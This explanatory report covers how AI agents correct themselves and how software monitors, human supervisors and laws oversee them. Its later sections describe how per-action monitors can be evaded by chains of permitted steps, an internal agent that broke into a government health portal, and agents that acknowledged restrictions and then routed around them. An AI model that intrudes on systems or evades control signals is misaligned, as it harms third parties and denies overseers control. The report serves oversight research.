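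In their work on agent cybernetics, Wang and colleagues recommend giving a programming agent a summary every 20 to 50 steps, with the original specification and lists of finished work, pending work and requirements the program fails. If the number of failures does not fall over several summaries, the system should reformulate the goal or ask a person instead of attempting more routine corrections. The design is sensible because it restates both the goal and the current state, but the interval is a recommendation, not a measured result. The lists also need to come from tests, because if the agent compiles them from its own account of its work, every summary will repeat an early mistake.

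Repeating the specification also protects it from being lost. When a context grows too long, many systems compress it into a summary. *The Horizon Gap* warns that this can silently erase constraints from the original instructions. The agent can then break a rule that is no longer in its context.

### One agent steering another

Reminders on a fixed schedule arrive whether or not the agent has drifted. In *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (October 2026), Shen, Gong and colleagues trained a second model to decide when to intervene as an agent answered questions by searching Wikipedia. In a typical fault, the agent kept searching for a film after its first search had identified the actress the question was about.

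After each step, the steering model makes a quick yes-or-no judgement of whether an intervention could change the outcome. If the answer is yes, it reasons at greater length and writes a correction. To train the steering model without changing the agent, Shen and colleagues returned to intermediate points in earlier runs, tried several corrections at each, and let the agent continue to the end. They compared the results with uncorrected runs from the same points, so the steering model learned where a correction matters and which ones help.

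Shen and colleagues scored answers with F1, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely an answer's words match the correct one. Across seven sets of questions, the agent averaged 42.70 alone and 49.36 with the trained steering model, which intervened 0.93 times per task. They also tested steering on a team of five agents with different roles, which scored 42.49 without steering.

| Setting | Change with untrained steering | Change with trained steering |
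|---|---|---|
| One agent, about one intervention per task | +1.84 | +6.66 |
| Five agents, interventions at about a quarter of turns | −1.04 | +3.90 |
| Five agents, steering at every handoff | −7.14 | +5.34 |

Untrained steering did more harm the more often it intervened. At every handoff between agents, it could add guidance or reject the work and require another attempt, and the number of turns per task rose from 9.2 to 24.1. Strong feedback from a noisy thermometer does similar harm. Training improved the judgement behind each correction, and frequent intervention then helped. With a single agent, the gain reached 17.11 points at the highest frequency tested.

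The steering model was stronger than the agent it supervised, so part of the gain may come from its greater ability rather than from well-timed feedback. Shen and colleagues partly controlled for this by having the same model write a plan at the start or check the answer at the end. Both helped less than steering, even after similar training. The trained model also improved three agents it had never supervised, by 5.92 to 15.78 points.

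Search questions are a fairly easy setting for this kind of supervision because the tasks are short and a useless search does little damage. Mistakes are harder to find in longer tasks. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to identify the first mistake in long runs, and the best found it in 26.8% of software tasks and 32.3% of terminal tasks. A much smaller model that they trained to do this did better than any of the six.

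## When AI self-correction helps and when it harms

Shen and colleagues had a second, stronger model steer the first. It costs less to ask a model to check its own answer and revise it if necessary. The model that made the error is then also the sensor that looks for it and the controller that corrects it. A model that misread a question may misread it again while checking. It may also find fault with a right answer and replace it with a wrong one.

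### Repairing some answers and spoiling others

Suppose a model answers a set of questions and then revises every answer once. Let p be the share of answers that are right at first, r the share of wrong answers that the revision repairs, and h the share of right answers that it spoils. One round changes p by

r(1 − p) − hp

With p = 0.90, r = 0.30 and h = 0.05, the revision repairs 3 answers in every 100 and spoils 4.5, so accuracy falls from 90% to 88.5%. The repair rate is six times the damage rate, but the model starts with nine times as many right answers as wrong ones.

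If the rates stay the same, accuracy falls to 87.5% after two rounds and 86.9% after three, and approaches r/(r + h), or 85.7%. At that level, each round corrects about 4.3 answers in every 100 and spoils the same number, so accuracy holds steady while individual answers keep changing. The limit does not depend on the starting accuracy, so a model that began at 50% would rise to 62.5% after one round and approach the same 85.7%.

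Revision raises accuracy only if h is less than r(1 − p)/p. The table shows how quickly this limit tightens when r is 0.30.

| Accuracy before revision | Damage rate at which revision breaks even |
|---|---|
| 50% | 30% |
| 75% | 10% |
| 90% | 3.3% |
| 95% | 1.6% |
| 99% | 0.3% |

Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that when 95% of answers are already right, revision lowers accuracy if it spoils more than one right answer in 19, even if it repairs every wrong one.

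Revising less often does not raise the limit. If the model revises a randomly chosen half of its answers in each round, r and h both halve, and accuracy moves more slowly towards the same 85.7%. A lower gain can stop a shower's temperature from swinging, but raising the limit here requires a higher r relative to h, which largely means the model must get better at telling its wrong answers from its right ones.

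### Measured rates

In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) tracked 29 open-weight models' answers before and after revision on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), GSM8K (school maths problems) and Corr2Cause (whether a causal claim follows from stated correlations). Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and test, including 20 of the 28 on BoolQ. The table gives some of the detailed counts as percentages.

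| Model and test | Accuracy before | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, Corr2Cause | 64.2% | 26.5% | 3.4% | +7.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | +6.5 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | +1.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 |

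The two Llama models repaired the same share of their wrong answers. The smaller one changed right answers to wrong ones more than three times as often, but still gained 25.5 points because it had so few right answers to lose. However, its starting accuracy of 17.4% is far below the scores usually reported for this model on GSM8K, so in some of the "repairs" it may only have finished an answer or put it in a readable format. Zhang counts unreadable answers as wrong, and warns that output limits and the way software extracts answers can change the measured rates.

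The wording of the request matters too. Zhang tested five instructions on 11 models, using BoolQ and keeping the first answers fixed. All five lowered average accuracy. A neutral request to double-check lowered it the least, while stronger encouragement to switch answers added more errors than corrections.

A model can also revise only some of its answers. Zhang trained small classifiers to decide whether to ask for a revision, based on the first answer and signals such as the model's confidence. Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.8% on BoolQ without revision, 72.3% when it revised every answer and 86.0% with the classifier. But on Corr2Cause, Qwen3-Coder-30B's score rose from 56.1% to 83.7% when it revised every answer and stayed at 56.1% with the classifier. Zhang calls the classifier results exploratory because the surviving records do not confirm that every classifier was tested on questions outside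 its training data.

Zhang's panel has no commercial frontier models. Liu and Meng tested some in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, using two sets of maths problems and one of commonsense questions. Repeated self-correction raised o3-mini's accuracy by 3.4 points and Claude Opus 4.6's by 0.6, left o4-mini's unchanged and lowered GPT-5's. Only models that changed fewer than 0.5% of their right answers to wrong ones avoided a loss. OLMo in Zhang's table gained with a rate of 1.4%, so 0.5% is not a general limit. The break-even rate depends on how many answers are wrong at first and how many of those the model can correct.

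Liu and Meng also changed the prompt so that the model verified its answer before revising it. GPT-4o-mini's damage rate fell from 2% to zero, and a loss of 6.2 points became a gain of 0.2. The gain was small because avoiding damage does not help a model repair the answers it got wrong.

### How well the rates predict new results

The formula for a single round must be correct once the repaired and spoiled answers are counted, because it is only arithmetic. Predicting later rounds is a harder test. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, measured the rates in one round, calculated the accuracy of later rounds from them, and compared the predictions with five actual rounds. The predicted and actual curves matched closely for eight models on eight sets of questions. The final accuracy did not depend on the starting accuracy,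 as the formula requires.

Reitich had a model solve arithmetic problems at five levels of complexity, then solve them again with a worked solution in its prompt. Reitich then used rates measured on two sets of problems to predict the accuracy at each level in a third, new set. The average error was 0.9 to 1.5 percentage points when the worked solution came from the same model, and 2.7 to 5.1 points when it came from a different one.

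Those predictions used separate rates for each level. In one pairing of models, predictions from a single pair of rates for all levels were off by 0.8 points when the new set had the same mix of levels, but by 7.1 points on average when it contained just one level. Separate rates cut the 7.1-point error to 3.8. A company that measures r and h on easy customer questions cannot assume the same rates for hard ones.

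The rates can also change from round to round. In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025) gave six models up to five rounds of revision. When the models wrote free-form answers, most of the helpful changes came early and the harmful ones increased later. Accuracy rose in the first round or two, then often levelled off or fell. Constant rates can explain the levelling off, but they can't explain a rise followed by a fall unless r and h add up to more than 1, because accuracy would otherwise move steadily towards its limit.

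The set-up may explain the difference. Yang and colleagues showed the model only its latest answer, whereas Rahmani and colleagues kept all the earlier attempts in the context, where earlier mistakes can make new ones more likely, as they did in Sinha's adding task. When the models chose from a fixed list of options, few answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

The rates also change because the easy cases leave the loop first. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, a study of GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repairing their own programs, found that recovery depended overwhelmingly on the task. The programs still broken after one round are therefore likely to be the hard ones, so r should fall. h may change for a similar reason. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) describes models that became steadily worse at recognising the right answers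 still in the correction loop, presumably because those answers had looked wrong to the model before. Even so, self-correction in that study repaired more answers than it broke.

### Why a model misses its own errors

Whether a model corrects an error depends partly on who appears to have made it. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) cites tests by Tsui in which models corrected an error attributed to a user or a tool but failed to correct the same error in their own output. The "blind-spot rate" averaged 64.5% across 14 open-source models. Adding the word "Wait" after the model's output cut the rate by 89.3%, to about 7%. The models evidently had much of the ability they needed but did not use it by default.

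A prompt is less likely to help with an error the model does not understand. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, gave three older models 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems and asked them to verify the answers they had got wrong. DeepSeek solved 94% of the problems and corrected 16.7% of its errors. GPT-3.5 solved 66% and corrected 26.8%, and Claude 3 Haiku solved 70% and corrected 29.1%.

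Li suggests that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors. By the models' own classification, 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were slips in calculation, which a second look can catch, while most of DeepSeek's came from misunderstanding the problem or from faulty logic. If Li is right, better models face a stricter condition, because p rises while r falls. At the measured rates, GPT-3.5 could spoil up to 13.6% of its right answers without lowering its overall accuracy, but DeepSeek could spoil only 1.1%.

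There is little evidence for this. DeepSeek made only 30 errors and corrected five, so its true repair rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 35%, a range that includes the other two models' rates. Zhang's results do not show a simple decline either, as the DeepSeek model in that table started at 79.5% and repaired nearly half its errors.

Li's results over several rounds fit the idea of deeper errors better. If each round repaired the same share of the remaining errors, and no repaired answer went wrong again, three rounds would fix 61% of GPT-3.5's errors, 64% of Haiku's and 42% of DeepSeek's. When the models could check and re-solve up to three times, they actually fixed 68%, 61% and 20%. DeepSeek made almost no progress after the first round. The prompts differed between the two tests, so the comparison is rough.

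Detecting errors and correcting them also turned out to be surprisingly separate abilities. GPT-3.5 detected 82% of its wrong answers and Haiku only 10%, yet Haiku corrected slightly more. A model can happen to reach the right answer by solving the problem again, without having detected the mistake.

### Overshoot and oscillation in CyberCorrect

*CyberCorrect* (Wu, Liu and Shu, 2026) explicitly treats self-correction as a control loop. On 440 reasoning tasks, a plain "please reconsider" raised GPT-4's accuracy from 58.4% to 61.2%. But a revision made the output worse in 22.7% of tasks ("overshoot"), and the final answer changed and then changed back in 14.5% ("oscillation"). The tests covered only GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, which are now old models, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

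Their own system gives each output a severity score between 0 and 1, based on whether five separate attempts agree, the model's stated confidence in each step, and its assessment of whether each step follows from the one before. The system then prompts for a specific repair, such as redoing the arithmetic in step 3.

The system stops when the score changes by less than 0.05 from one round to the next. If the score rises by more than 0.1, it restores the previous version. If an answer changes and then returns to what it was two rounds earlier, it stops and picks the version with the lowest score. It never runs more than three rounds.

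With these rules, accuracy reached 79.8%, overshoot fell to 8.2% and oscillation fell to 3.6%. Removing the rollback rule, which undoes bad revisions, lowered accuracy by 2.7 points and nearly doubled the overshoot. Removing the error detector lowered accuracy by 7.4 points, so better measurement contributed more to accuracy than rollback did. The full system made 14.7 model calls per task, compared with one for an uncorrected answer.

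Wu and colleagues count an overshoot when the severity score rises by more than 0.1, whether or not a right answer has become wrong, so the 22.7% figure does not measure h. The same score also triggers the rollback, so CyberCorrect's low overshoot is partly due to the system acting on the score later used to evaluate it. The accuracy gain is stronger evidence because it is measured against known answers.

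The stopping rule has a similar weakness, because the detector's score can become steady while the answer is still wrong. If a shop takes 20% off and then another 15% off the reduced price, the total discount is 32%, but a model may add the two figures and get 35%. In Wu's example the five attempts disagreed, which exposed the error. If all five had confidently given 35%, the score would probably have stayed low and the loop would have stopped there.

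The control-theory terms that Wu and colleagues use describe what the answers did but don't explain why. In the shower, gain and delay determine whether the temperature overshoots and how long each swing lasts, but they measure neither for the answers. Answers can flip back and forth by chance alone. With r at 0.30 and h at 0.05, 1.5% of right answers would go wrong in one round and come back in the next, even if no correction was too strong. The comparison between rollback and windup protection is also loose, because windup protection stops a running total from growing and CyberCorrect has no such total.

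Wu and colleagues say they use control theory as a "design vocabulary", and they offer no proofs of stability. It led them to keep earlier versions and to stop when revision no longer helped, and both rules improved the results. Liu and Meng's term "stability threshold" is less apt. It refers to the break-even condition from the two-rate model, and a loop that fails this condition can still be stable. The loop in the worked example fails it and settles smoothly at 85.7%.

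### Checks from outside the model

An outside check brings in information that the model did not produce. Reitich's reanalysis of an experiment by Huang and colleagues shows how much this can matter. GPT-4 answered 191 of 200 GSM8K problems correctly, but only 183 after reviewing its own work. It had only nine wrong answers to repair, so it must have spoiled between 8 and 17 right ones. When the experimenters used the answer key to limit revision to the wrong answers, the model repaired four and could not spoil any right ones, which raised the score to 195.

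In most real tasks, a model has no correct answers to check its work against. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey of earlier research, found no study in which a model prompted to give feedback on its own answers had successfully corrected them on general tasks. Self-correction did work when the model received reliable external feedback or had undergone large-scale training in self-correction.

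Ishay and Lee (2026), in *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, used a logic solver as the outside check. The model translates a puzzle into a program of logical rules, such as "a bird flies unless it is a penguin". The solver runs the program and returns either its solutions or an error message, and the model decides whether to accept the result or rewrite the program. Across five models and six benchmarks, revisions raised average accuracy from 54.6% to 78.0%. For o4-mini, accuracy rose from 36.6% to 82.3%.

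The comparison does not separate the effect of the solver's feedback from that of extra attempts, but the types of error that disappeared suggest that the feedback mattered. In three sets of puzzles, revision cut the number of programs that would not run from 360 to 18, while the number that ran but gave a wrong solution rose from 117 to 127. A solver can detect a missing bracket or a contradiction, but it cannot check whether the rules describe the original puzzle correctly, because it has no access to that puzzle.

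The model still has to judge that part itself, so the system is only partly an outside check. Gemini 2.5 Pro was wrong in 5% of the cases where it accepted a result, and DeepSeek V3 in 37%. Revision could also do harm, as when DeepSeek V3 fell from 71.0% to 55.3% on questions about whether a conclusion holds in at least one possible interpretation of the rules.

Advice from another model is also outside information, but it may be wrong. In one of Reitich's tests, Llama 3.2 solved 83.8% of 500 arithmetic problems alone and 67.4% after seeing worked solutions by Mistral, a weaker model at this task. Mistral's score rose from 34.6% to 85.2% when it saw Llama's solutions. Reitich also had Llama revise 357 of its own programs that already passed their tests. Llama broke 28 of them working alone and 100 when its prompt also included material written by Mistral.

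Even accurate feedback does not guarantee a correction. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CCTU*, gave nine models 200 tasks that required tools and imposed an average of seven kinds of constraint, such as a maximum number of tool calls or a required answer format. Software checked every step and explained any violation in detail. No model completed more than 20% of the tasks while obeying all the constraints, and the models made limited use of the explanations. Some of those failures could no longer be corrected when the feedback arrived, because a model that has used up its permitted tool calls cannot get them back.

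## How people, monitors and laws correct AI agents

If an AI agent sends a company's money to a fraudster, noticing the mistake afterwards will not get the money back. The agent's own feedback loop therefore runs inside other loops, which can block an action, change the agent's instructions or switch the agent off. These outer loops work at very different speeds.

| | Software check | Human supervisor | Institution |
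|---|---|---|---|
| What it observes | Each proposed action and the recent record | Requests for approval, messages and results | Incident reports, audits and complaints |
| What it compares this with | Fixed limits and the agent's usual behaviour | What the person wanted | Laws, contracts and published commitments |
| Who can intervene | A program that blocks the action or stops the agent | Anyone with the authority to refuse, redirect or stop it | The company, a regulator or a court |
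| How long it takes | An instant for a forbidden action, many actions for gradual drift | Seconds to hours | Days to months |

All of them depend on seeing what an agent does, and frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

### Software that checks each action

Agent platforms commonly check whether an agent has permission for the action it proposes. In *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, Marín and Chaudhary (2026) point out that such checks judge each action without considering earlier ones. An agent can stay within its permissions while its behaviour drifts, or reach a forbidden result through a series of permitted steps. To address this, they propose an Agent Viability Framework and describe RiskGate, a program that implements it.

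The framework allows an action only if

S ≥ B + ε

S is the agent's observed capacity, which the program estimates mainly from how well the action fits the normal pattern of behaviour. B is an estimate of the risk that is not visible in the action itself, and ε is a safety margin. Suppose S is 0.9 and ε is 0.2. If B is 0.6, the action passes because B + ε is 0.8, which is less than S. If B rises to 0.75, the sum is 0.95 and the program blocks the same action.

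B has three parts. The first measures drift by comparing the mix of recent actions with a reference mix. The program uses the last 300 transaction outcomes and the last 200 tool calls, and sets its alarm so that chance alone would trigger it at most 1% of the time. The second measures bias by comparing how often the program blocks one group of customers with how often it blocks everyone else. The third, which Marín and Chaudhary call the "reality gap", covers sequences of actions that are harmful together even though each action is harmless on its own.

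RiskGate runs separate tests rather than adding these up, and a failed drift or sequence test is enough to block an action. Marín and Chaudhary call the formula a design principle, not a theorem, and allow for more terms, such as one for deception by the agent.

Their fraud example shows why the program needs several tests. An attacker attempts five transfers of $4,800 to the same account within half an hour. The bank requires a second approval only above $5,000, so each transfer passes that check. The mix of actions hardly changes, so the drift measure reaches only 0.002, far below its alarm level of 0.085. The sequence test flags three or more transfers to one destination that are each below the limit but together exceed it. It blocks the fifth transfer, after $19,200 has gone. The third transfer already meets the rule as written, and blocking it would have halved the loss.

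Drift takes longer to detect. If an agent's behaviour changes abruptly, the new behaviour makes up only a tenth of the tool-call record 20 calls later. A shorter record would show the change sooner but would also vary more by chance, so the alarm level would have to be higher.

### A controller that can only tighten

RiskGate has a second controller, the Autopilot, which can tighten the limits but never loosen them. It relies on a "viability index" between −1 and +1, a weighted average of how far the system is from breaking its limits on drift, bias and instability. The Autopilot fits a straight line to the last 50 values of the index and estimates when the line will reach zero. It tightens a limit if the index falls below 0.3, if the estimated time is too short, or if the system has already broken any limit. If a limit is as tight as it can go and the problem remains, the Autopilot stops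 the agent.

Marín and Chaudhary give two reasons for this rule. An attacker who tricked the controller into loosening its limits would defeat the safeguard while it still appeared to work. The two kinds of mistake also have different consequences, because a bank can release a wrongly blocked payment later but may never recover a stolen one.

The rule does prevent the limits from oscillating, because a limit that can only move one way, and only as far as a fixed floor, must eventually settle. The agent's behaviour can still oscillate, for example if the agent switches between two tools as the program blocks each in turn.

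The drawback is that false alarms add up. Suppose each one lowers a limit by 5% of its current value, and the Autopilot stops the agent when the limit falls below half its starting value. After the fourteenth false alarm, the Autopilot would stop an agent that had done nothing wrong. At one false alarm per hundred checks, this would happen after about 1,400 checks.

It could happen sooner, because tightening the drift limit lowers the index. The index measures the distance between drift and its limit as a fraction of that limit. If drift stays at 0.03 and the limit is 0.085, the index is 65%. Tightening the limit to 0.04 cuts it to 25%, although the agent is behaving as before. The lower index then leads to further tightening, which is positive feedback. Marín and Chaudhary acknowledge that the forecast cannot separate real drift from the effect of the Autopilot's tightening, and accept this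 as an error on the safe side.

They also expect tightening to help, because blocking unusual actions should push the record back towards normal. They assume it can do this faster than the agent drifts, and leave testing that assumption for later. Their theorem, which they describe as "deliberately weak", proves only that the Autopilot always has a permitted move, since stopping is always permitted.

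A halt is acceptable for bank transfers, where it mostly causes delay. It is less acceptable for an agent halfway through moving a hospital's patient records, because stopping there could also do harm. A person has to step in after a halt, and also to undo excessive tightening.

Limits can loosen automatically in one way. A learning algorithm tries different alarm levels and gradually favours those that have worked best. Marín and Chaudhary consider this compatible with their rule because it is slow and responds to accumulated evidence. It still brings back some of the risk the rule was meant to remove, since a patient attacker could try to influence that evidence. Oddly, the algorithm also penalises a wrongful block twice as heavily as a missed anomaly, although the framework is supposed to err towards wrongful blocks.

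### A late warning

In another of their examples, the learning algorithm causes the problem. An agent screens 500 loan applications, 12% of them from a minority group. At first the system blocks 12% of applicants from every group. As the algorithm adapts, the minority group's rate climbs steadily towards 38% while everyone else's stays the same, even though no single decision breaks a rule.

After 300 applications, the gap between the groups is 15.6 percentage points and the index is a healthy 0.76. The index is forecast to reach zero after another 1,219 applications, but the system will break its own fairness limit, a gap of 25 points, after only about 181 more. In the example, the Autopilot acts in time because the operator has also set a separate target for the gap, not because of the forecast.

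The forecast fails because the index is an average, so good scores on two measures hide a bad score on the third. Fairness counts for 30% of the index, and its worst possible score is −1. If the other two measures stay as they are, the index can't fall below about 0.35 however unfair the decisions become, so it would never reach the 0.3 that triggers tightening, let alone zero. Marín and Chaudhary call the forecast "conservative", but overestimating the time left makes its warning late. They suggest forecasting each limit separately, which would have given the right answer here.

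The example also shows the weakness of having only two responses, tightening and stopping. The system blocks the minority group too often, and neither response unblocks anyone. By Ashby's law, the Autopilot lacks the response it needs. Marín and Chaudhary get round this by having it penalise wrongful blocks more heavily and counting that as tightening. The penalty is a sensible remedy, but it works by making the algorithm block less.

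These examples are calculations with assumed figures. Marín and Chaudhary state that they have not measured how often RiskGate detects a problem, how often it raises a false alarm or how long it takes. They compared the design with eleven failures that other researchers had recorded in live agents. They rated its coverage as high for two, both involving exhausted resources or denial of service, partial for eight and low for one, in which agents worked together. These ratings are a fair account of what the design might catch, but they give little support to the claim in the abstract that the framework's properties are "collectively sufficient" for documented failures.

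### People who approve and interrupt

A human supervisor knows things that the software does not. *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (Schrills and Franke, 2026) describes a person and an AI system as coupled control loops, each with its own information, goals and ways of acting. In emergency care, for example, an algorithm can predict from health data what a patient will need, while the staff know that a patient who doesn't speak the language will need more. The combined loop works badly if either side's information is missing or out of date, or if their goals contradict each other. Schrills and Franke offer the model as a way to organise design and research, and have not yet tested its predictions.

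Schrills and Franke cite two problems with human supervision that are well documented in research on automation. People who mostly watch an automated system lose track of what it is doing, and perform worse when they have to take over. They also become complacent and check less carefully when the system is usually right. Schrills and Franke expect AI to make such problems worse, because its internal workings are harder to follow and its behaviour is less predictable.

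Complacency makes sense given the feedback a supervisor gets. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a supervisor who approves everything without reading it will be right 99.9% of the time and will almost never see an error that might change the habit. Careful reading takes time on every request and rarely turns anything up. Telling supervisors to pay attention does little to change this, but mixing in test requests that look harmful but are safe to approve would show them when they had made a mistake.

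The amount anyone can read is also limited. An agent that acts every ten seconds and asks permission each time makes 360 requests an hour. A supervisor with five such agents has two seconds for each request. If the agents ask only about the riskiest 2% of actions, the supervisor gets 36 requests an hour and has 100 seconds for each.

INFORMS's *The Agentic Governance Gap* (2026), an opinion piece from a professional society for operations research, recommends this kind of selection. Under its proposal, companies would sort actions by how serious and how hard to reverse they are, and require a person to confirm the worst. This is a much better use of attention, but it depends on accurate sorting, because the supervisor never sees an irreversible action that the software classes as routine.

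Even 36 requests an hour may be too many. If each takes an average of 90 seconds to review, the supervisor is busy 90% of the time. When requests from a large fleet of agents arrive at random and some take much longer to review than others, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 13.5 minutes before a review begins. At 20 requests an hour, the average wait is 1.5 minutes. An agent does no harm while it waits, but a long queue puts pressure on the supervisor to approve faster and on the company to require fewer approvals.

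INFORMS argues that companies are already deliberately removing the reviewer, because they buy agents to get rid of the human bottleneck. The piece gives no figures for how common this is, but the incentive it describes is plausible, since an agent that must wait 15 minutes for permission loses much of its advantage over an employee.

The alternative is to let the agent act and have a person ready to interrupt it. This avoids the queue, but the person must notice the problem, decide what to do and reach the controls while the agent keeps acting. INFORMS recommends drills that measure how long this takes, since companies often haven't tested their stop mechanisms under realistic conditions. Many also cannot list all the agents they run. If it takes five minutes to notice a fault, twenty to find someone with the authority to stop the agent and one second to stop it, a faster switch would barely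 shorten the delay.

A person's attention and reaction time can be enough to correct an agent that makes few risky requests and waits for the answers, or one whose mistakes a person can undo. They are not enough when an agent takes fast, irreversible actions without waiting, the case Wiener warned about in 1960.

### Institutions that act on reports

Institutions usually learn of a problem after it has happened, but unlike a supervisor, they can fine a company, change the law or take a product off the market. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) mentions that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department made a leading AI company switch off two of its main models because there were signs that users could get round the safeguards.

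The EU's AI Act requires a feedback loop for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 9 requires providers to manage risks throughout a system's life, and Article 14 requires them to design it so that people can oversee and stop it. Article 14 also addresses the danger of people relying too heavily on the system's output. Under Article 72, providers must keep collecting data on how the system performs once it is on the market.

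Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, Article 73 of the EU AI Act will give providers at most 15 days to report a serious incident to the authorities. The limit is ten days if someone has died, and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

The deadline runs from the day the company becomes aware of the incident. It limits how long the company can wait to report a known incident, but doesn't make the company discover incidents sooner. A company that seldom checks its records can meet every deadline and still report incidents months after they happened.

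Frequent audits can shorten the time before an incident is discovered. If an auditor examines the records every 90 days, an incident at a random moment goes unexamined for 45 days on average. The auditor may also miss it. A random sample of a million runs out of a billion has one chance in a thousand of including any particular run. Finding a rare event in records of that size therefore requires software that searches all of them, and the software will find only what someone has thought to look for.

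Public records help other companies and governments learn from an incident. The AI Incident Database, for example, lists an OpenAI agent's break-in at an Australian government website as incident 1707, but a listing doesn't oblige anyone to act on it.

### The Medicare portal

The break-in happened early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, on a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November.

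OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare portal, which belongs to the agency Services Australia. It found a way to make the portal's server carry out its instructions, then read some program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information.

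| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office knows | 92 |

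OpenAI sent its email at 2:42 in the morning to an address meant for security tips from the public, and nobody at the agency read it for almost 36 hours. That wait accounts for very little of the 92-day delay. 54 days passed before OpenAI is known to have documented the breach, another 29 before it wrote to the agency, and 9 more while the Australian government passed the news on internally. If OpenAI had written on 12 August, it would have shortened the delay by more than three times as much as the government could have by passing on the email instantly.

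A reporting rule like the EU's would have helped only in part. A fifteen-day deadline counted from 12 August would have made OpenAI write by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did, but would not have shortened the 54 days before 12 August. The EU's law does not cover a breach in Australia, and this one might not have counted as a serious incident anyway, since no one is known to have suffered harm.

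OpenAI found the breach by searching back through billions of training and evaluation runs. The company deserves credit for looking, but the search came too late to stop the agent, and neither software nor a supervisor had stopped it at the time. The flaw that the agent found was in a public website, so anyone else could have used it during the delay. The agency was still confirming the flaw 88 days later.

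The response then became public and quite fast. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reported on 24 September that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, was extremely concerned and thought OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach. Four days later, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) for both the unauthorised access and its handling of the response.

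On 6 October, 109 days after the breach, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. He said the company had introduced new measures to prevent a repeat, according to *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026). The inquiry thus learned that OpenAI had acted, but to find out whether the measures worked, it would need evidence about what the company's agents did afterwards, such as a later search of their records by someone outside the company. The Australian government wants to introduce an AI safety law in 2027.

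In this case there was a company to question, whereas *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) examines agents that many separate people run on the open internet, and that find and deal with one another without a central operator. More than 770,000 had registered on one social network for agents, though only about 12% were active during the period studied. Ruan looked for 64 functions that a lasting society needs, according to a sociological theory, and found at most 19% of them among these agents, with no coordination between the functions. The percentage depends heavily on the theory and on Ruan's judgement. Whatever the percentage, an incident report is of little use if nobody knows who runs the agent.

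### Which loop should researchers strengthen?

Some researchers think the main problem is a lack of mathematics. In *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) argues that alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, needs formal control theory. Testing shows how a model behaved in the situations tested, while control theory can sometimes prove that a system will stay within limits across a range of conditions, including untested ones. Perrier also divides AI systems into ten layers, from computer hardware to government policy, so that researchers can work out how a correction at one layer affects the others.

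Perrier illustrates the idea with a model in training. A controller adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and a safety score depends on those weights. To make the problem solvable, Perrier assumes that the score is a weighted sum of those numbers plus random noise. Standard methods then give the best correction. But any guarantee would apply to the simplified equation, whereas a real language model's behaviour depends on its weights in a far more complicated way. Perrier answers that control theory has tools for uncertain systems and can at least estimate how much control people have.

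Amo Alonso and Pavone write that retraining a model is also feedback, but the slowest kind, and that no training can cover every situation in which people will use the model. They propose controllers that measure what the model is doing as it produces text or takes actions, and correct it immediately. Engineers learned to control jet engines without completely understanding them, because they could measure and correct a few important quantities.

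The comparison is encouraging, but it depends on measuring the right quantities. An engineer can put a thermometer in an engine and knows what temperature will damage it. No comparable sensor can detect whether an agent is being honest or has understood what its user wants. Control theory could help a good deal where reliable measurements exist, as with an agent's spending or the number of files it deletes, but qualities like honesty and understanding would first need a reliable measure.

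Li, Feng and Sun (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should treat *controllability* as a goal in its own right, because a model that behaves well on average may still carry on when told to stop. They define controllability as the ability of an AI system to be reliably interrupted, overridden, redirected and restricted while it runs, without becoming less useful the rest of the time.

They set five requirements for a control signal. It must take priority over the task and work in time. The system must enforce it instead of merely encouraging the model to comply. The signal must also stay in force over later steps and leave a record that others can inspect.

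Li and colleagues tested an agent based on GPT-5.2 on 900 high-risk tasks, each with a safety condition or control signal that the agent was supposed to obey. It failed to do so in 63% of the tasks. Publicly available safeguards reduced this only to 58% or 59%. The agent often acknowledged a restriction and then looked for another way to reach the same result. Li and colleagues conclude that agents tend to treat such signals as "conversational preferences".

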